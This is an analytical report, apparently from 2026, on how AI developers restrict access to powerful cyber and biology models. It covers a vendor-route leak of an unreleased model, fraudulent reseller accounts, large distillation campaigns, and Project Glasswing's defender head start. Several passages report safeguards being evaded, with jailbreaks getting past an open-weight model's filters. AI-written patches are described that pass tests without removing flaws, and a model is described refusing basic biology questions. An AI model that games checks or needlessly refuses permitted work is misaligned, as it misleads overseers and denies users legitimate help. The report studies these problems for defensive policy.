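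The leak exposed a weakness in how Anthropic had limited access. Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's state cybersecurity center, explains that Glasswing manages the risk of misuse by confining the model to secure partner and vendor environments "with strong access controls". It also notes that unauthorized users had reportedly got in through a vendor. A list of 40 organizations understates how many people can reach a model because it omits staff at the developer's suppliers, who may never have been vetted as customers are.

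A Russian-speaking criminal who had earlier robbed hotel-booking and payment companies broke into an AI vendor's testing system and took its keys to several developers' models. The attacker then targeted roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. According to Anthropic, the attacker wanted access to a Claude model that had not yet been released, and more than a dozen different attempts to reach it all failed.

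The Discord group, which included someone with legitimate access, got in on the first day, while a capable criminal without such a contact never got in. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that a developer should worry at least as much about its suppliers' staff as about its login security.

### Resold and fraudulent accounts

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. The agency, quoted in Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, said attacks had become cheaper because attackers were combining widely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The main point of the NCSC's post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, was that the attackers were exploiting old and well-known weaknesses.

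Resale had become common enough for the NCSC, a national agency, to name it alongside open models as one of two ordinary sources of AI for criminals. The NCSC mentioned the two together, so its statement doesn't show how many attackers bought resold access.

Resellers sell access to a developer's model to people who couldn't or wouldn't open an account themselves, such as customers in China, where Anthropic doesn't sell Claude. They open accounts in bulk with false identities and stolen cards, and also use keys stolen from real customers. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

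Many people may use a single account. Anthropic found one, opened with a randomly generated email address, that relayed requests for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. An identity check on that account would at best have identified the reseller. Some resellers also cheat their customers. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold cheap access to a different model under Claude's name, stole its buyers' Anthropic logins, and sold those to other resellers.

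Resold access can support large operations. A Chinese app studio that obtained Claude this way ran more than 20 dating apps in which AI personas pretended to be human. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 personas talked with at least 25,000 people. Anthropic banned the studio's accounts and shared what it knew with the other AI companies whose models the apps used.

In response, Anthropic tightened verification in February for student accounts, startups and security research programs, because fraudsters exploited these most often to set up fake accounts. The abuse of security research programs matters for the later access tiers, since any program that offers a group better terms gives other people a reason to pretend to belong to it. By September Anthropic was also asking for identity verification when it saw signs of resale or of use from a country it doesn't serve, and banning accounts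 that failed. It now tries to trace a network to the organization behind it, so that it can act against all the accounts together.

Criminals have responded to identity checks on other services by stealing from people who complete them. The Russian-speaking attacker who wanted the unreleased Claude model also got fake sign-ups past automated checks at exchanges and marketplaces, and stole documents and logged-in sessions from people who were signing up legitimately. A verified account is worth more to a thief than an unverified one, so a developer that asks for IDs should expect thieves to target its own customers in the same way.

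Resold access mainly helps buyers get around country limits and hide their identity. A resold ordinary account still has the usual safeguards, so it is much less useful to attackers than access from an approved defender would be.

### Copying a model through its answers

A company can copy part of a model's ability without getting its weights. It sends the model many questions and trains a weaker model to imitate the answers. This is called distillation, and developers routinely use it on their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. Anthropic forbids outsiders to do it with Claude.

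In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges (requests and their answers) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic had noticed huge numbers of near-identical requests aimed at a few abilities, such as coding. It attributed the traffic to the companies based on technical details, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

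Anthropic's September figures were much larger.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges Anthropic observed |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

These total about 190 million, roughly twelve times the February figure, though some of the increase may reflect better detection. At its peak, Alibaba was making nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or around 850 per account. A legitimate business's software could easily send that many, so the rate alone would be weak evidence of misuse. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly shifted its traffic to another group.

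These accusations come from a competitor that cites the copying as a reason to keep US limits on chip exports to China. The three companies accused in February had not responded publicly when TechInformed covered the story. Some support comes from OpenAI, which told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to harvest answers, according to Just Security.

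All the campaigns targeted models that Anthropic sells to the public. The company had seen no attempts to copy Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. Copying a model takes an enormous number of requests, which one of a few dozen known organizations could hardly send unnoticed. A short customer list may therefore protect better against copying than against a curious contractor.

Filters seem to help as well. Zhipu tried to extract the hacking abilities of Claude Fable but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's best model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. One developer's strict safeguards help less when a comparable model with looser limits is available elsewhere.

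A harder problem for the filters is that, according to Anthropic's own research, distillation can help a model reach dangerous abilities in hacking or biology even when the collected answers contain little about those subjects. The copy picks up general reasoning. Fable and Mythos are the same model, so a rival that collected only Fable's harmless programming answers might still gain some of the skill that makes Mythos dangerous. The safeguards don't carry over to the copy, and several of the accused companies publish their models' weights.

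According to Anthropic, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as coming from its Kimi model. Anthropic could not have identified those customers through any check on its account holders.

Anthropic has responded by making Claude's answers less useful for training other models. Claude now summarizes its reasoning instead of showing it in full, and since Fable 5.1, new API accounts have had less freedom to alter earlier parts of a conversation. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gave early evidence that its new methods had cut the data copiers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports the same result as a 10- to 100-fold fall in the reasoning text extracted.

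That is a large drop, but Anthropic can count only the copying it detects. SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, which produces no suspicious traffic. Even if a campaign the size of Alibaba's shrank by 90 to 99 percent, 1.5 to 15 million exchanges would be left, and the upper figure is close to what all three companies together collected in the campaigns Anthropic exposed in February.

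### Whether leaky limits are worth having

Sceptics can conclude from these cases that determined people get access anyway. The speed of the Mythos leak did not surprise David Lindner, a security executive interviewed by Fortune. Resellers replace banned accounts, Zhipu found an easier target, and the attackers the NCSC described could avoid the developers by using an open-weight model. On this view, ID checks and refusals burden honest customers and only inconvenience the others.

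Defenders of restriction can answer that a leak to a few people is much better than a release to everyone. A handful of Discord users got Mythos Preview in April. Had Anthropic released it to the public without safeguards, the people behind the ShinyHunters break-ins would have had it too. They were willing to use Claude for crime, but in the cases Anthropic investigated up to August, it found malicious hacking only on older or weaker models, not on Fable or Mythos. Restriction also wasted some attackers' time, including that of one who tried more than a dozen times to use an unreleased model without success.

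Still, the ShinyHunters affiliates did serious harm with the older models. They got into an airline's systems holding tens of millions of passenger records and took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider. Limits on the strongest models could prevent only whatever additional damage those models would have made possible, and nobody has measured that.

Evidence is mixed on whether restricting access makes abuse traceable. Anthropic traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers. But when a criminal uses a stolen key, an identity check identifies the key's owner, not the criminal. The check does let the developer contact the owner, who can cancel the key and help find out how it was stolen.

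Both sides rely on cases of abuse that were discovered, which are probably not representative. Mass copying gets noticed because of its volume, and the Discord group was exposed because its members talked to a reporter. A criminal who borrows a colleague's login and asks two questions a week would create neither the volume nor the publicity. Anthropic says its published cases are the most notable and novel, not typical misuse, so they can't be used to estimate how common abuse is. Its finding of no malicious hacking on Mythos also depends on its monitoring, which apparently hadn't stopped the Discord group after two weeks.

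Monitoring is weakest where the developer keeps no records. Anthropic says researchers linked to hostile states have evaded its controls partly by abusing zero-data-retention agreements. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards should narrow this gap.

Much of the disagreement arises because attackers need different numbers of successes. A company copying a model needs hundreds of thousands or millions of answers, so a measure that blocks nine tenths of them can seriously damage the project. Someone who wants to lock a hospital's records may need only one working exploit, and one afternoon with a stolen Red account could be enough. Partial restriction is therefore a fairly good defense against copying but a much weaker one against a skilled criminal. It mainly delays the criminal until an open-weight model can do the same work, and the delay helps only if someone is fixing the hospital's software in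 the meantime.

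## Releasing to defenders first

Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected defenders early use of Claude Mythos Preview, is the best-documented attempt to use such a delay. The defenders found flaws very quickly, but the fixes have come much more slowly. An open-weight model with similar abilities also arrived sooner than Anthropic had forecast.

### Project Glasswing, April to October 2026

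The public learned of Mythos after Anthropic accidentally exposed a draft blog post in March, according to *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (Nolan, 2026). In the draft, Anthropic described the model as far ahead of any other at hacking and predicted a wave of models that would outpace defenders. Shares in several security companies then fell 5% to 11%.

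On 7 April Anthropic announced the program with 11 partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

Anthropic looked for partners whose code many others depend on. A fix to Microsoft's software or the Linux kernel also protects organizations outside Glasswing, such as hospitals. Partners could scan their own code and open-source code, look for flaws in compiled programs without the source code, and test systems by trying to break into them. Anthropic covered much of the early cost and promised a public report within 90 days.

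In June Anthropic added about 150 organizations and explained its choices a little more. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new group included power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware organizations, which the first group had mostly lacked. Many supply software to governments and companies. Each new organization had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model, so some probably started well after the announcement.

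In April Anthropic had stressed finding flaws, but by June it planned to shift its support steadily toward reporting them, fixing them and installing the fixes. It estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers would eventually need the most advanced tools. The roughly 200 members were at most about 0.1% of that number.

A week after the expansion, the public release of Fable 5 left Glasswing members with a head start only in hacking. In October Anthropic merged Glasswing into its wider program for vetted security teams.

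### The argument for a head start

Old software contains flaws that nobody has noticed. A flaw in a hospital's patient-records program may have been there for ten years because the few people able to find it were looking at something else. Anyone with a strong AI model can find it with little effort.

If everyone gets the model on the same day, the criminal has to find the flaw and write an exploit, while the company that makes the program has to find the flaw, confirm it, write and test a patch, and persuade hundreds of hospitals to install it. The company's job takes longer, so a simultaneous release favors the criminal. A head start is meant to give defenders time for the extra steps.

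Releasing a model to defenders first helps a hospital only if the hospital's software is patched before attackers get a comparable model. Someone with access to the model has to examine the patient-records program, which is unlikely if its maker is a small firm that Anthropic has never heard of. The maker then needs staff who can check the report and write the patch, and the hospital has to install it. A leak like the one on Glasswing's first day leaves less time for these steps.

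The warning that comes with a head start may help even people who never get the model, and some of the benefit doesn't depend on patches. In its May update on Glasswing, Anthropic advised organizations to require more than a password at login, make their networks' default settings safer and keep thorough logs. A hospital can do all this without access to any restricted model, and these steps protect against flaws that nobody has found yet.

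Anthropic hopes to give defenders a "permanent advantage" rather than only a delay, since they could clear out old flaws and check new code before releasing it. Results from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, complicate this. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The older model had missed most of the flaws the newer one found, and a still stronger model may find flaws that Mythos missed. Defenders would then need a new head start with each big jump in ability.

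### A worked example

Suppose a new model can find 10,000 serious flaws in widely used software, the makers of that software can together patch 200 flaws a week, and attackers get a comparable model after 26 weeks. The makers patch 200 × 26 = 5,200 flaws before then. If users install 70% of those patches in time, they close 3,640 flaws, and 6,360 are still open when the attackers get their model.

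In general, the number of flaws closed is the smaller of the number found and the number the makers have time to patch, multiplied by the share of patches that users install. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Flaws patched | Flaws closed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,200 | 3,640 |
| Defenders find all the flaws in 1 week instead of 13 | 5,200 | 3,640 |
| Makers patch 400 flaws a week | 10,000 | 7,000 |
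| Users install 90% of patches | 5,200 | 4,680 |
| The lead lasts 17 weeks | 3,400 | 2,380 |
| Half of all reports are wrong, and each takes as long to handle as a real one | 2,600 | 1,820 |

Under these assumptions, a program that spends its whole budget on finding flaws faster would waste it, because the makers already have more reports than they can handle. Doubling the rate of patching lets them finish all 10,000 in 25 weeks, and users then close 7,000.

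The example is harsher than reality in one way, because makers can choose which flaws to patch first. If 2,000 of the flaws accounted for most of the danger, makers could patch those in ten weeks, provided they could identify them.

In other ways, the calculation is too optimistic. It counts the 1,560 flaws with uninstalled patches as no worse than before, but attackers can use a published patch to find the flaw. It also treats each flaw as either open or closed, but 70% of the hospitals might install a patch while the other 30% remain exposed.

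### What the partners found

By 22 May, Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities they rated high or critical. Most partners had found hundreds each. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and its team considered the false-alarm rate lower than that of human testers. Several partners told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

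There are also signs that some partners fixed flaws faster. Palo Alto Networks' latest release contained over five times as many patches as usual, and Oracle was fixing vulnerabilities several times faster than before. A head start should work best for companies like these, which repair their own products with paid staff and control how updates reach their customers.

The partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws by July, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software had found 5,500 more by October, according to Claims Journal. More than 33,000 of these, about a quarter, have so far been rated critical or high.

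The figure of 129,000 comes from a survey of a limited number of partners. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. That is possible, but the partners who answered may be the ones who used the model most, in which case extrapolating from their results would overstate the total. Outsiders can't check, because companies seldom publish the flaws they find and fix in their own systems.

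Little of this work is visible in the public CVE catalog. The catalog gained 93,450 entries from all sources in 2026 up to 9 November, according to *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data. VulnCheck could attribute only 442 of them, about 0.5%, to Anthropic.

VulnCheck reads this as a sign that Glasswing has delivered little. But a flaw in a bank's internal payment system would probably never appear in the catalog, since nobody outside the bank runs that software. A flaw that Microsoft used Mythos to find in Windows might be listed without any mention of Anthropic. The gap between 129,000 and 442 is still very large, and Anthropic could narrow it by publishing how many of the partners' flaws now have patches.

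### Fixes in open-source software

Outsiders can follow the process most closely for open-source software, where Anthropic scans the code itself and reports flaws to the maintainers, the people, often volunteers, who look after a project. Anthropic records each finding in a public ledger, at first only as a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from the full report. The hash doesn't reveal the flaw, but changing a single letter of the report would change the hash. When Anthropic later publishes the report, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the text is the same. This proves that Anthropic had written the report by the time it posted the hash, but not that the flaw is real.

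As of 2 November, the models had suggested 37,966 possible flaws (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 projects, and the maintainers had released patches for 629.

VulnCheck counted only 217 fixes in the ledger for the same date. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) lists the rest of the 7,349 entries as 4,866 reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed, 193 not yet reported, 1,654 duplicates and 419 that Anthropic had withdrawn.

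The two counts nearly match on how many flaws Anthropic has reported, since 217 and 4,866 add up to 5,083, but they differ on how many of those the maintainers have fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the two, points out that Anthropic's 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never answered the report, while VulnCheck used only the status shown in the ledger. It is unclear why the ledger marks so few as fixed.

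The difference between the ledger and the dashboard matters most for the trend. VulnCheck points out that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 candidates between early September and early November, while the ledger gained only 15 fixes. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws in September, so by that measure fixes rose by 208.

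The dashboard's figures for May survive in a message on the security mailing list run by Openwall (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Candidates | Reported to maintainers | Patched, on the dashboard | Marked fixed in the ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 | — |
| Early September | 26,153 | 2,298, by the ledger | 421 | 202 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 | 217 |

Between May and November, Anthropic reported about 149 of these flaws a week, while maintainers released about 23 patches a week. The share of reported flaws with a patch rose from 6% to 12%, but the backlog grew. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch the remaining 4,458 flaws.

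This estimate is too pessimistic for several reasons. Maintainers had only recently received many of the reports, and they usually get 90 days before the finder publishes a flaw. Anthropic also misses some patches that maintainers release without an announcement, and some reports are false alarms that need no patch. But 90 days is about half of a 26-week lead, so a maintainer who gets a report in the second half could meet the usual deadline and still release the patch after the lead ends.

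VulnCheck also compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 candidates and gets a fix rate of well under 1%. That comparison is too harsh, since no person has checked most of the candidates and Anthropic hasn't reported them. Even the more favorable count, 629 fixes out of 5,087 reports, leaves seven in eight reported flaws without a known patch.

### Why fixes come slowly

Within weeks of the launch, Anthropic recognized that Mythos Preview could report flaws much faster than volunteer maintainers could fix them. By May, several maintainers had told the company that they were severely short of time, and some had asked it to report flaws more slowly. The high- and critical-severity flaws that the model found took two weeks to patch on average.

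Before a report reaches a maintainer, a person normally has to reproduce the flaw, judge how serious it is, check whether a fix already exists and write an explanation. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports a resulting backlog: people had reviewed only about 6,000 of the more than 29,000 candidate flaws found in six months of scanning.

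The delay also has a downside. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them about the flaws. Duplicate reports are another sign of the backlog. Anthropic lowered its total of reported flaws in November because many reports duplicated its other findings, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026). Maintainers had presumably spent some time reading about the same flaw twice.

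Anthropic responded by opening a free scanning service to open-source projects on 8 October. Projects that join get regular scans by its strongest models and sort through the findings themselves. Anthropic had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything at once. This removes the queue at Anthropic but moves the checking to maintainers, who were already short of time.

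One example is curl, a program for transferring data that runs on a vast number of devices. In May, its maintainer Daniel Stenberg wrote that hours of checking had reduced five "confirmed" findings from Mythos to one minor flaw. In November he gave the status of 34 of the 45 reports the project had since received through Glasswing. Nineteen described no vulnerability, six were of low severity and nine still needed assessment. Curl now requires reports of low and medium severity to be made publicly, because of what it called an "avalanche" of reports from all sources.

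A single project can't represent all 680, and curl has had more scrutiny than most software. Still, its case casts some doubt on Anthropic's 94.2% rate of confirmed findings, which covers only the 17% of candidates that outside firms have reviewed. The rate also counts real bugs as correct even if the maintainer already knew about them or doesn't intend to fix them, for instance because attackers can't normally reach that part of the code.

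Severity ratings have a similar problem. Among flaws with both ratings available in September, Claude had rated 91.5% critical or high, while maintainers had rated 51.3% that way. When nine in ten reports are labeled urgent, a maintainer can't use the label to decide what to do first. Fixing the most dangerous flaws first would avoid the harsher version of the worked example, but it depends on ratings that aren't yet reliable.

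KIberblick's publisher runs a much smaller search for flaws. It has reported 120 findings in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. The publisher checks every finding and supplies reproducible evidence before a maintainer sees it. This suggests that careful checking leads to more fixes, although the publisher is describing its own service and the checking limits how many flaws it can report.

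#### Patches written by AI

One way to speed things up is to let the model write the patch too, as many Glasswing partners do. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, researchers at the password-manager company 1Password, tested how well this works in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*. They used ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 with the looser safeguards that the two developers give vetted security workers. They asked the models to patch six serious and complex flaws, varying the instructions and how much the models could experiment. A patch counted as a success only if it blocked every known way to exploit the flaw and didn't wrongly change what the program did.

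Both models had low success rates. They often blocked some routes to the flaw and left others open, or added code that passed the tests without removing the cause. Some patches subtly changed how the program behaved. The researchers concluded that highly automated patching was, for now, more likely to create new problems or hide old flaws than to fix them, and that skilled engineers had to supervise it.

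The study chose difficult flaws and didn't test Mythos, so results may be better with ordinary flaws or stronger models. An engineer who knows the program could also use a partial patch as a first draft. But a hospital's supplier with nobody to check the patch might install one that looked right and assume the flaw was gone.

#### From patch to installation

Anthropic warns that its count of patched flaws doesn't show that users have installed the patches. Hospitals often delay updates because a faulty one could stop equipment they need, so the patient-records program may remain vulnerable for months after its maker releases a fix.

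This delay has become more dangerous. When a programmer publishes a fix for an open-source program, anyone can compare the old and new code to see what changed. Turning that change into an attack used to take an expert. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, could do it for Firefox. They used fixes from the patch gap, the period when Mozilla has published fixes in its code but hasn't yet shipped them to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. Opening a web page was enough to let the attacker read files on a person's computer and steal their saved passwords.

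The 271 fixes by Mozilla, a Glasswing partner, are one of the best arguments for the project. If even Mozilla's patches can expose users for a while, suppliers that update twice a year have a much bigger problem. Releasing many fixes during defenders' head start could show attackers many places to look once they get a good model. Fixing flaws is still better than leaving them for attackers to find, but the benefit depends heavily on how quickly the last users install the update.

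### How long the lead lasted

In early June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. It worried that some would release them without safeguards against misuse.

Research groups have measured how far open-weight models lag behind hosted ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July, compared open-weight models with older hosted ones on 70 hacking tasks. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best hosted models from four months earlier. On simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack in many steps, it matched a hosted model from just under seven months earlier. The institute had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in 2025, so the gap had narrowed.

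In October the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were 6 to 7 months behind the best hosted models at hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3, by then the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's hacking index, scored about the same as the best hosted models had that much earlier.

| Source | What it estimates | Implied end of Glasswing's lead |
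|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | Many companies reach Mythos's class in 6 to 12 months | December 2026 to June 2027 |
| AISI, July | Open-weight models lag by 4 to 7 months | August to November 2026 |
| Epoch AI, October | Open-weight models lag by 6 to 7 months | October to November 2026 |

The last two rows count from the launch on 7 April and assume that open-weight models would catch up with Mythos Preview as quickly as they did with earlier models. AISI warned against taking this for granted because Mythos Preview was one of the largest jumps it had seen.

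GLM-5.3 came out in August, at the early end of these ranges. On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Like Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself. In Anthropic's tests, simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards.

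Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but the Firefox experiment supports Anthropic's description of what GLM-5.3 can do. Epoch AI's index is a little less alarming. If its lag of 6 to 7 months is counted back from GLM-5.3's release in August, the model matched the best hosted models of January or February, before Mythos Preview. But an attacker may not need a model as capable as Mythos if a slightly weaker one can already write working exploits.

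A reasonable estimate of the lead is therefore four to seven months. Under the worked example's assumptions, defenders would close 2,380 flaws with a 17-week lead and 4,200 with a 30-week lead. The longer lead helps considerably, but doubling the rate of patching would help more.

The lead was also much shorter for some defenders than for others. Apple and Microsoft had Mythos Preview for at least four months before GLM-5.3 appeared. The power companies, water suppliers and healthcare organizations that joined in June probably needed the most time to prepare, but they had three months at most, even if they met the security requirements on the first day. A security team that applied after the merger in October had no lead over GLM-5.3's users.

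Some observers thought the lead was nearly worthless well before August. In late June, Uren (2026) argued in a security newsletter that progress in open-weight models had made the debate over access to Mythos moot. Uren was commenting on a joint warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). Uren was right that restrictions could not hold for long, but they can still be useful because a company can fix a lot of its own code in a few months.

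On 27 August more than 100 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, called for a global effort to strengthen security during a narrow "defenders' window". *100-plus companies call for ‘global surge’ in AI-powered cyber defense* (Otto, 2026) reports that the signatories blamed old bugs, unpatched software, weak logins and excessive permissions for much of the danger in their open letter. Many of them sell tools for fixing these problems, so the letter is partly an advertisement, but the weaknesses it lists fit what happened in the following months.

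The end of the lead had some benefits for defenders. GLM-5.3 is available to freelance researchers whom OpenAI and Anthropic have refused and to suppliers in countries they don't serve. It also costs less, though for attackers as well as defenders. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with the older Claude models and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

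The rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC reported began in September, shortly after GLM-5.3 became available. A burst of critical flaws followed in October, including those known as PHP2Shell and others in GitLab, a service where programmers store and manage code, and people began calling the month "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, adds that emergency security teams were under strain and that the cryptocurrency exchange Binance had a major incident at the end of the month.

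Attacks rose as soon as the head start ended, but that doesn't show that it failed without an estimate of how many attacks would have happened otherwise. Suppose attacks went from 100 a week to 200. Glasswing prevented 200 attacks a week if they would otherwise have reached 400, and none if they would have reached 200 anyway.

The attackers in the NCSC's report relied mostly on old weaknesses, whereas Glasswing's partners were looking mainly for unknown flaws in major software. Finding new flaws doesn't protect a company that hasn't installed last year's update. The autumn attacks are therefore a poor test of whether the partners closed the flaws they found, and better evidence of how slowly organizations install patches and replace weak logins.

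Public disclosure of critical flaws is also ambiguous evidence. A flaw can become public because an attacker exploited it, or because a defender found it first and announced the fix. A successful head start would produce many announcements, so a large number in October could partly reflect that success. The announcements can also cause harm if attackers use them to exploit the flaws before users install the patches.

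A lack of disasters would not settle the question either. A few weeks before Black October, Lambert, who writes about open-weight AI models, argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had published Mythos's weights in April, because GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month and little seemed to have changed. But by the time GLM-5.3 came out, Mozilla, Microsoft and others had been repairing software since spring, so its effect is weak evidence of what an open Mythos would have done in April.

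Lambert revisited the argument at the end of October and mostly stood by it, but was "nervous about it". By then the trouble had mainly affected companies that run large digital services, and public infrastructure had not gone down. Lambert pointed out that finding an exploit is only one step in an attack, and that someone who can break into Firefox still has to get people to visit a harmful page. Lambert expected turbulence and expensive work for the software industry, but no sudden collapse.

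VulnCheck credits 442 catalog entries to Anthropic and knows of only two that attackers have exploited. One is a critical flaw in Ghost, a program for publishing websites, that let outsiders read a site's database without logging in. VulnCheck concludes that the flaws Anthropic finds are not very useful to attackers. The low number could also mean that a head start let maintainers fix the flaws before attackers learned of them.

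To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know, for each successful attack, whether a defender had already found the flaw, when the software's maker released a patch and whether the victim had installed it. Anthropic's ledger will provide some of this information for open-source software as Anthropic publishes more reports. Only the partners have the dates for the far larger number of flaws in their own products.

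## Restricted access to biological capabilities

Vetted access to AI models for biology began before Project Glasswing. By May 2025, Anthropic was exempting some users from the filters that blocked help with biological and similar weapons. Staff vetted these users by hand, checking whether their organizations were legitimate and followed Anthropic's policies, and how well they protected their information.

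Harmless work is harder to tell from harmful work in biology than in cybersecurity. OpenAI and Anthropic both let approved security firms attack a system if its owner agrees, but consent can't make a dangerous experiment safe. Good and bad projects can also look alike for a long time. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, which require scientists to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. Another example is captopril, a blood pressure drug that came from research on the toxic parts of snake venom. A classifier that reads a single request from either project could easily mistake it for harmful work.

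### Complaints after Fable 5's return

Claude Fable 5 was public for only three days in June 2026 before a government order took it offline. Soon after it returned on 1 July, some users reported that it had become worse and was blocking basic biology questions, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout* (2026). The filter Anthropic had added in the meantime dealt with hacking, so it probably doesn't explain these blocks. Anthropic had blocked almost all biology from the first day, and many people may not have noticed in June.

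The complaints continued into August. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model* reports that some sessions stopped mid-task and that the blocking had become a running joke. One observer joked that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made".

Neither account gives the number of working biologists among these users. Anthropic provides better evidence about professionals. In August, after loosening the filters, it conceded that Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development. Later that month, its *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) offered 10,000 scientists free or discounted subscriptions for a year, but researchers in biology and chemistry remained limited to Opus models.

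Anthropic defends the strict filters by citing its own tests, which suggested that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon help they couldn't find elsewhere. It also believes that AI's greatest benefits will come in biology and medicine. If Anthropic is right about both, strict filters block more benefit in biology than in most fields, and wrongly loosening them would also do more harm there.

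### Programs for life scientists

In September Anthropic said it had set up a biology access program in partnership with the US government and would soon open it to more scientists. By November researchers could apply to its Life Sciences Verification Program. Members get Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that are more permissive for biology, which implies that the models still refuse some requests.

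Members benefit from looser limits on the Opus models as well as from access to Mythos. Anthropic tested its models on designing proteins that attach to a chosen target. Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off scored 82.6%, and Mythos 5.1 scored 79.1%. For this kind of work, looser limits seem to matter about as much as having the strongest model.

Anthropic stores life scientists' Mythos traffic for 30 days by default, and it lists no exception for them like the one it makes for some security customers. This could deter a drug company that wants to keep its compounds secret.

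OpenAI has separate programs for its general models and for GPT-Rosalind, its family of models for life-science research. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reported that only selected business customers could use GPT-Rosalind when it came out in April. It now has two tiers, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*.

| Program | Who may apply | What members get | What stays restricted |
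|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Life Sciences Verification Program | Life-science researchers, with access going to vetted organizations | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet with looser biology safeguards | Requests that the remaining safeguards cover |
| OpenAI Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organizations whose mission fits the research | General models for biology | Any use outside the approved application |
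| OpenAI Rosalind Discovery | Organizations, and labs at US universities | An older Rosalind model for reading literature, analyzing data and planning experiments | The Research models; OpenAI also monitors use more strictly |
| OpenAI Rosalind Research | Organizations that pass a further review | Models for advanced biology, with GPT-6 Rosalind Research for a limited group | Use in products for outside customers |

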